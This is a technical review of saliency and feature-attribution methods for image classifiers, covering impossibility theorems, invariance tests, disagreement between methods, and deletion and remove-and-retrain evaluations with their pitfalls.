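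To test whether the maps contain enough information for the decision, they fed guided backpropagation maps back as images into a ResNet-18 that classified 92.47% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The network was more often right about images whose maps led to much the same output as the originals than about those whose maps led to a very different output. This is weak evidence that the map contains what the network used, because any recognisable sketch of an object might lead a network to the same answer.

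The class-switch test raises a more serious problem for these maps. If a map is the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", it cannot show which information supported either answer. A random network poses a similar problem, because its map reproduces the whole image even though its output is meaningless. The theorems and experiments support the more modest reading that these maps show which parts of the image reach the network's active neurons, but not how the network then uses them.

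### Impossibility theorems for Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Integrated Gradients uses the true gradient, so none of these arguments apply to it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines its limits. The theorems also cover SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features using Shapley values from cooperative game theory.

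Both methods are complete, meaning that their values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the average score for the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if a network's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel's value depends only on that pixel's function.

People often use such values to predict how a network would behave if the input changed a little, such as whether the score would rise if a pixel were brighter, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on overall survival.

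#### The assumptions and the main theorem

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary within some range around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside this range. A bright pixel and a black baseline would satisfy this. The second is that the kind of network in use can match simple piecewise linear functions outside the range, whatever its score does within it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do so.

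Suppose a user has to say whether the score rises or falls as one pixel gets brighter, and may look only at the map. Let $a$ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable network whose score rises, and $b$ the same for the least favourable network whose score falls. In this notation, the theorem states that for every complete and linear method

$$a + b \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves $0.5 + 0.5$, and always answering "rises" achieves $1 + 0$. No way of reading the map guarantees a sum above 1.

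Three made-up networks show why. Each network's score depends only on one pixel, which has a brightness of 0.8 in the image and 0 in the black baseline. By completeness, the pixel's value in the map is the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0.

| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Value of the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Network 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
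| Network 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

Networks 1 and 2 produce the same map, but near 0.8 one network's score rises and the other's falls. A user who sees only the map must treat them alike, and so is wrong about one of them. Networks 1 and 3 behave identically near 0.8 but have different maps, so the zero for network 3 does not mean that the pixel has no effect.

This happens because the feature's value depends on the score at the baseline, which is far from the actual image. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the image and any value, some network behaves that way while the feature receives that value. They extend the result to groups of features.

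Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems limit how much a user can infer from the values of an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorems loosely when it says they show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity.

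#### Average cases and experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, because a guarantee that covers even the least favourable network is a strict standard. For functions of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they compared the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. For suitable baselines, the signs differ for between a quarter and half of the functions.

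They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each of 20 test examples, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. They checked whether the attribution predicted the direction of the change and whether it identified the features to which the output was most sensitive.

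Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

They also proved that for small enough changes, the gradient can identify without error whether the score is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still have no guarantee. The plain gradient's result on images does not necessarily contradict this theorem, because a change of 10% may be too large for the gradient at the original image to remain a good guide. The image experiments also used only ten single pixels per image, whereas people usually judge whole regions of a saliency map.

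#### What the theorems leave open

Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory does not rule out that training gives real networks extra structure that makes the values more informative. In their experiments, they found no sign of this for single pixels in small networks. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly.

The theorems also do not cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, so they are not evidence for or against them. Nor do they apply to uses of the values other than predicting what would happen if a pixel changed. The formula for Integrated Gradients still guarantees that its values add up exactly to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, but it is a mistake to read those values as such a prediction.

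A user who wants such a prediction can change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit $L$ on how steeply the score can change. Suppose the question is whether varying one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the score by at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

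$$1 - \left( 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta} \right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a probability of about 92%. The number of network runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate of over 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

Methods that cover or blur parts of an image, such as occlusion maps, need far fewer runs. Bilodeau and colleagues note that these methods often do better than Integrated Gradients and SHAP in experiments, but that no one has yet proved which questions they are reliable for.

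## Experiments in which the map changes but the prediction does not

A saliency map can fail by changing while the prediction stays the same. Researchers have produced such changes by encoding the pixels differently, altering a network's class scores, adjusting a method's settings and replacing one method with another. This failure is the opposite of the one detected by the randomisation and class-switch tests, in which the map stays the same when the network or the class changes.

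### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that make identical predictions from differently encoded images. The first network receives an image $x$, and the second receives $x + m$, where the shift $m$ is the same for every image. To cancel the shift, they changed the bias of each neuron in the second network's first layer from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, so that

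$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

All later layers receive the same values in both networks, so the outputs are the same. The gradients are also the same, because the two networks have the same weights and the same active ReLUs.

A single linear neuron with weights (2, −1) and a shift of (2, 2) is enough to show the effect on the maps.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (3, 5) |
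| Bias | 0 | −2 |
| Output | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −3) | (6, −5) |

Gradient times input ranks the second input higher in the original network and the first input higher in the shifted one, although both networks produce the same output.

Kindermans and colleagues propose that when the input is transformed, a saliency map should change only as much as the model's behaviour does. They call this requirement input invariance. They tested it on MNIST digits with a fully connected network of three layers, each with 1,024 ReLUs. One version of the network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. In a further test, they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of shifting every pixel by the same amount.

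The methods included PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans had helped develop. Both use the training data to estimate which input patterns drive each neuron. These estimates depend on how pixel values vary together, which adding a constant does not change.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Not shown, but the same argument applies |
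| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | Different map | Different map |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged. In a last experiment, the shift contained a hand-drawn cat, which was visible in the maps that gradient times input, relevance propagation and both versions of Integrated Gradients produced for a handwritten digit.

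Input shifts patterned like a checkerboard or a cat are less of a threat to convolutional networks than to fully connected ones. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own bias, which can cancel whatever the shift adds at that neuron. A convolutional filter has the same bias at every position, so the bias can cancel a uniform shift, except near zero-padded borders, but usually not a shift that varies across the image.

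Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. An edge detector would pass the version that adds the same value to every pixel, because the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same. Guided backpropagation passed even though its maps hardly depend on the chosen class.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that someone can deliberately alter an image slightly so that its map changes greatly but the prediction stays the same.

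### Whether the baseline should shift too

One objection to the test by Kindermans and colleagues is that changing the input encoding also changes what the baseline represents. A baseline of zeros is a black image when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a white image when they run from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients therefore compares the digit with black in one network and with white in the other, so the maps should differ.

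*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a formal version of this idea, affine scale invariance, among the axioms for attribution methods. If someone converts a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the attributions should stay the same as long as the input and the baseline each still represent the same temperature as before. Using a baseline of 0 in both versions breaks this condition because 0°F and 0°C are different temperatures. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved that a family of path methods satisfies the axiom. Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight path, belongs to that family.

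In the example above, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 2) along with the input gives (2, −3) in both networks. The same fix works for the checkerboard. The black baseline passed the uniform test because Kindermans and colleagues defined it as the lowest pixel value in the data, so a uniform shift moved the baseline too. It failed the checkerboard test because they did not add the pattern to the baseline.

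The reply is convincing for Integrated Gradients, but gradient times input has no baseline to adjust. It always gives pixels with a value of zero no importance, and what zero means depends on how a programmer prepared the images. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, trained their 2013 network on images centred on zero. For that network, gradient times input gives no importance to average pixels rather than black ones.

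The reply also doesn't settle which baseline to choose. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), favour a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image, because the values then divide up the score itself. But many baselines can meet this condition. In the original network above, (0, 0) and (1, 2) both have a score of zero. Integrated Gradients gives (2, −3) with the first baseline and (0, −1) with the second. Both pairs add up to the output of −1, but only the first pair attributes any of it to the first input.

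Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods, but object that this handles one transformation at a time and that nobody has a general way of choosing baselines.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Changing the class scores themselves can affect the plain gradient too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If one adds the same function $g(x)$ to every class score, the probabilities stay the same:

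$$\frac{\exp\big(S_c(x) + g(x)\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(S_{c'}(x) + g(x)\big)} = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}(x)}$$

The factor $\exp g(x)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

Suppose two networks each have a single input $x$ and two classes. The first has the logits $(2x, 0)$ and the second has $(0, -2x)$, which is the first pair with $-2x$ added to both logits. The table gives their values at $x = 1$.

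| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Probabilities | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.88, 0.12) |
| Derivative of the first logit | 2 | 0 |
| Derivative of the second logit | 0 | −2 |
| Derivative of the first probability | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A plain gradient map for the first class would be blank in network 2, although $x$ alone decides between the classes in both networks.

This result complicates Simonyan and colleagues' choice of class scores over probabilities, which they made to rule out gains that come merely from lower scores for other classes. In network 2, the first class's probability can rise only in this way, because its own score is always 0 and a larger $x$ lowers the other class's score. Their reason makes sense for generating a picture of one class in isolation, but a prediction depends on how the scores compare, which cannot be determined from one score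 alone.

The problem extends to any method that explains a single logit. In an occlusion map of logits, the value for each region changes by the amount that covering the region changes $g$. Zeiler and Fergus plotted probabilities, so their occlusion maps would not change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect at the last convolutional layer of a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever class the network assigned, while heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same.

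#### Why ordinary gradient maps still look sensible

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine $g$ even in an ordinary network, where nobody adds such a function on purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why gradient maps show recognisable structure at all.

One suggestion is that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. On this view, the logit of class $c$ is the log probability of an image given that class, up to a constant. The gradient then marks the pixels whose change would make the image more typical of the class. These pixels are not necessarily evidence for choosing that class over others. Wheels, for example, make a picture more typical of a car but do not help to tell a car from a lorry.

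To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with an extra objective that brought the implicit model closer to the real images, another with an objective that pushed it further away, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels ranked lowest in each map with the image's mean value and measured the network's accuracy. If those pixels are unimportant, accuracy should hardly fall.

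The network with the closer implicit model and the one with the gradient penalty did best, and the one with the worse implicit model did worst. The two best networks might just have coped better with missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps from all the networks to choose which pixels to remove from the input of a single ordinary network. Maps from the two best networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradient maps did.

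This fits their hypothesis, since maps from another network can reflect what the images have in common but not the peculiarities of the network under study. But it could also mean that the two networks have less noisy gradients. The gradient penalty was not meant to improve the implicit model, yet images generated from the network trained with it were the most recognisable. An independent classifier assigned 80% of them to the intended class, compared with 59% for the ordinary network.

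Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid maps based on logit gradients or, if they cannot, to use networks trained with one of the two helpful objectives.

#### Explaining probabilities instead

The shift does not affect the probabilities, but their derivatives are close to zero when a network is very confident. In both two-class networks the derivative falls from 0.21 at $x = 1$ to about 0.00009 at $x = 5$, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate such small values. The gradient of the difference between the two logits avoids both problems in this example, because the difference is $2x$ in both networks. The resulting map explains why the network prefers one class to the other.

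In comparisons on real images, whether logits or probabilities work better depends on the method. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduces a relative of Grad-CAM that weights feature maps by the network's output instead of by gradients. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals when the weights came from logits, but separated them when the weights came from probabilities. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods of the Grad-CAM type also did better with probabilities, while methods of the Integrated Gradients type did better with logits. Results for gradient methods varied considerably between logits and probabilities. A paper that does not report which of these it used therefore omits a detail that can change its maps.

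### Sensitivity to settings

A map can change even when the network, the image and the method stay the same, because many methods have settings that the user must choose. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) varied one setting at a time on 1,735 ImageNet images that all its networks classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, trained to resist small changes to the pixels.

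The experiments tested SmoothGrad, occlusion maps, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. On images, LIME fits its linear model by greying out random groups of neighbouring pixels. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region that removes the class when blurred. The table gives the average SSIM between the maps before and after a change of setting, where 1 means the maps are identical.

| Method and setting | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
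|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies or up to 800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion, square of 53 pixels or 1 pixel more or less | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion, square of 29 pixels or between 5 and 53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

LIME maps of the same ResNet-50 prediction had an average SSIM of only 0.56 when they were made with different random seeds. The seed determines which random numbers LIME draws and has no effect on the network.

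Some of this variation is easy to reduce by using more noisy copies. Because SmoothGrad estimates an average, using sixteen times as many copies cuts the typical random error to a quarter. Changing the amount of noise in each copy also altered the maps, and more copies cannot remove that difference because each noise level defines a different average.

The size of an occlusion square also affects what the map measures. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black image of 224 by 224 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because the network still recognised the partly covered ball. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and became larger than the ball. These maps correctly show the effect of covering each square, but they do not outline the important region.

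Small changes in a map can affect results that depend on it. Changing the occluding square by one pixel left GoogLeNet's occlusion maps almost the same, with an SSIM of 0.92. But when Bansal and colleagues used those maps to locate the object, the error averaged 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for a typical image. Averages over a dataset hide most of this variation because increases for some images can offset decreases for others.

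The robust networks had steadier maps in most comparisons. With SmoothGrad, part of this advantage may come from their smoother gradients, since noise lowers the SSIM. The advantage also depends on the method. When the occlusion square changed a lot, the maps of the robust ResNet-50 were less stable than those of the ordinary one. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the combination of model and method, and cites medical studies in which the repeatability of maps depended on the network.

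### Disagreement between methods

Users who try several methods on one prediction often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted a different set of top features, a different order or a different sign as disagreement, but not a difference in the numbers alone, since methods use different scales.

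Krishna and colleagues measured how closely saliency methods agreed on 1,449 photographs classified by a ResNet-18. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so the two maps' pixel rankings were practically unrelated. Other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but their agreement may come from their similar procedures rather than from accuracy. Both scored the same predefined regions instead of single pixels, and both work by removing regions and observing the output.

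The results on tabular data suggest that the methods conflict partly because they compute different quantities. For networks trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two estimate each feature's contribution to the score.

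The earlier example of the score $5x_1 + 0.1x_2$ showed that slopes and contributions can rank the same inputs in opposite orders and both be correct. Disagreement between two maps therefore does not prove that either is wrong, but a user cannot choose between them without first deciding whether to ask about slopes or contributions. On photographs, even methods from the same group disagreed, so this difference cannot fully explain the disagreement. Noise in single pixels probably explains some of the rest.

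#### How practitioners choose

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for predictions on COMPAS. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose, for each pair of methods, the data point on which the two rankings agreed best. In 68% of responses, participants still judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, how recent its paper was, and whether the result matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation that confirms what the user expected cannot show that the model relies on something unexpected.

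The paper's summary reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know how to settle disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm", and five had no solution. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness. Some practitioners therefore lacked a sound procedure, but the sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

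#### Agreement as a goal

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different attribution methods agree more, and developers can control how much. This might spare users conflicting results. But it changes the network as well as the maps, so it cannot settle a disagreement about a network already in use. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, as when guided backpropagation and the positive-only relevance rule give nearly the same map for every class.

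Maps from different networks can also disagree. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares maps from networks that predict human judgements of whether an image is authentic. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures had low to moderate rank correlations on average, much lower than maps from networks with the same architecture, and the correlation varied widely from image to image. Unlike the two networks in the input-shift experiment, networks with different architectures do not compute the same function. They may rely on different parts of an image even when they reach the same answer, in which case faithful maps should differ.

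## Tests against features known to drive the prediction

To tell which of two conflicting maps of the same prediction is right, researchers need separate evidence of which pixels the network relied on. They can delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's performance drops. Or they can train the network on data containing a planted feature that it has to use, so that they know in advance what a faithful map should highlight.

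### Deletion and insertion

Bach and colleagues, who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, also outlined one of the first deletion tests. The experimenter ranks the pixels of an image by their values in the map, replaces them one after another with a neutral colour, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual score for an image as

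$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right),$$

where $f(x^{(k)})$ is the probability after $k$ deletions and $L$ is the number of steps. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.4. A higher score means that the map found pixels whose loss hurts the prediction quickly. The experimenter can also delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, and then the probability should hardly fall.

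An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly.

All these tests give the network images unlike any it saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of each ImageNet image with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal images then classified only 0.5% of test images correctly, down from 76.7%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. A large fall in a deletion test can have the same cause.

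### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues call their remedy ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the maps picked out informative pixels, the new network should be less accurate.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR to ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). For each attribution method, it removed the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels and trained five networks at each level. It also included two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and an edge detector. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. In the "removed" columns, lower accuracy is better for the method. The last column comes from a companion test that keeps only the highest-ranked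 10% of pixels, so higher accuracy is better there.

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient, signed | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
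| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad, gradient | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 | 53.4 |

Hooker and colleagues report that removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. Their full results contain one small exception: on each dataset, removing the 10% of pixels chosen by guided backpropagation lowered accuracy slightly more than removing a random 10%. Applying ordinary SmoothGrad to the gradient or Integrated Gradients did not improve either method.

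The result for the gradient does not apply directly to the 2013 map. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, which puts large negative values at the bottom, whereas Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values. Squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, and all three methods did slightly better than random when their values were squared.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both start, like SmoothGrad, with maps of several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad computes their variance. Suppose the derivatives at one pixel are 4, −4, 4 and −4 across four copies, and those at another pixel are all 1. SmoothGrad gives the pixels 0 and 1, because the first pixel's values cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 16 and 1, and VarGrad gives 16 and 0. The two methods are closely related,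 since

$$\text{mean of squares} = \text{variance} + (\text{mean})^2,$$

and for many images the mean was small. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these methods worked so well. They noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

### What a retrained network can show

ROAR replaces one problem with another, because it scores a retrained network rather than the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. They try to detect the second case by removing more and more pixels until no copy of the information is left.

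Neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar colours, so a new network can often work out a missing pixel from those around it. A speckled map might therefore correctly mark the pixels the original network used and still score badly on ROAR, because the new network learns to use their neighbours. For this reason, *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features than a measure of a particular model.

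An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of retraining also shows its cost. They generated data with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. The vector $a$ is non-zero only for the first four features, so only these carry information about $z$. The researchers then tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the other twelve features first. Without retraining, deleting those twelve quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, the accuracy stayed the same until the informative features began to go. Hooker and colleagues concluded that only ROAR had recognised the ranking as bad.

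But the original model does use the twelve features. They all contain the noise $\eta$, which also contaminates the four informative features, and a least-squares model uses them to subtract it. For example, if one feature is $z + \eta$ and another is $\eta$, the model should subtract the second from the first, even though the second contains no information about $z$. Deleting the second feature therefore harms the model. A retrained model can manage without the twelve features because the other four contain $z$ and $\eta$ in different proportions, which is enough to separate them. Both tests were therefore correct, but deletion without retraining measured what this model used, while ROAR measured what a model needs.

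### The shape of the deleted region

ROAR scores also depend on whether the removed pixels lie close together. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared removing randomly scattered pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area from images in CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. With half of each image removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. ROAR counts a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so the random rectangle would score very well even though it was chosen without any information from a network.

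This suggests that a map could improve its score simply by becoming blurrier, since blurring makes the highest-ranked pixels clump together. Song and colleagues show that such an improvement would not mean that the map had become more informative. Let $A$ be the map, $X$ the image and $Z$ the network together with the attribution method. If a procedure $k$ alters the map without access to anything else, the data processing inequality gives

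$$I(Z;\, k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z;\, A \mid X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. Blurring can destroy information about the network but cannot add any.

In one constructed case, a map's ROAR score improves while the map loses all its information about the network. An image has two pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and the label is the colour of the first. The map marks the first pixel in half of the cases and the second in the other half, depending on the network. If ROAR removes the marked pixel, the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If the map is first altered so that it always marks the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing. Lower accuracy means a better ROAR score, so the altered map scores better although it is the same for every network.

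Song and colleagues slightly blurred the maps from several methods in experiments on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers). This improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each value with the largest in its neighbourhood improved it in 74, though many of the differences were small. Across the unaltered maps, a measure of the deleted region's blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

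That correlation alone does not prove a bias, because better methods might happen to produce smoother maps. The blurring experiment and the random rectangles are stronger evidence, since neither could have added information about the network. They do not show how much of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad comes from their compact regions and how much from finding the right objects.

The companion test by Hooker and colleagues is a further reason for doubt. When only the highest-ranked 10% of pixels were kept, SmoothGrad-Squared did about as well as random ranking on ImageNet, and Integrated Gradients was seven percentage points better. On the other two datasets, SmoothGrad-Squared beat random ranking but not the gradient. The shape of the selected area could explain why the methods' order reverses between the two tests. Scattered pixels sample the whole picture, so they give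 more context than a compact region when kept and are easier to replace when removed. Hooker and colleagues gave this test less weight because most methods had similar scores.

Other ROAR experiments fit the same pattern. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a method that searches for important regions, did slightly better than the other methods on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method, InputIBA, did about as well as these two when its maps were smoothed. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and Integrated Gradients among the weaker ones.

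*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If exactly the pixels of every banana were removed, each image would contain a banana-shaped patch of average colour, and the new network could recognise bananas by their outline. Rong and colleagues proposed a variant, ROAD, in 2022 to reduce this problem. Blurry maps still had an advantage under ROAD. Song and colleagues found that a slight blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

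Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, use retraining to compare the top and bottom of a single map's pixel ranking. They train one network on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the same number of lowest-ranked pixels. DiffROAR is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. Its expected value for a random ranking is zero, and a negative value means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked ones.

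Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the derivative, so their results apply to maps like the one from 2013. The results varied by dataset. A perceptron trained on SVHN had positive DiffROAR scores at every level below 100%, but from all four datasets Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradients of ordinary networks can grossly violate the assumption that larger gradients mark more relevant pixels. Networks trained to resist small deliberate changes to the image satisfied this assumption reasonably well. DiffROAR still scores retrained networks, so it shares ROAR's main weakness.

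### How consistent deletion scores are

Deletion tests without retraining keep the original network, but their results can depend on small choices. Tomsett and colleagues examined these tests on a convolutional network that classified 86% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They used all 10,000 test images to compare the plain gradient map, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to relevance propagation) and an edge detector.

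The best-scoring method depended on the replacement colour and the order of deletion. When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour, and SHAP scored best with random colours. Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the order, putting the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last. Because an edge detector can win this test, it cannot be a reliable test of faithfulness.

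Tomsett and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the structure of images. Painting all the pixels along an edge in the average colour leaves a line with a different contrast, so an edge is still visible. The pixels that an edge detector ranks lowest are mostly in areas of even colour, so deleting them removes little that helps the network. Maps with negative values were also at a disadvantage in this version of the test, because the network was over 99% confident about most images and deleting pixels that supposedly counted against the class still lowered its confidence.

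They then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. Alpha is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in any version of the test was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. One method may therefore score clearly better on average over thousands of images, but this doesn't show that its map will be better for the next image. ROAR cannot compare methods on individual images because it scores each method only over a whole dataset.

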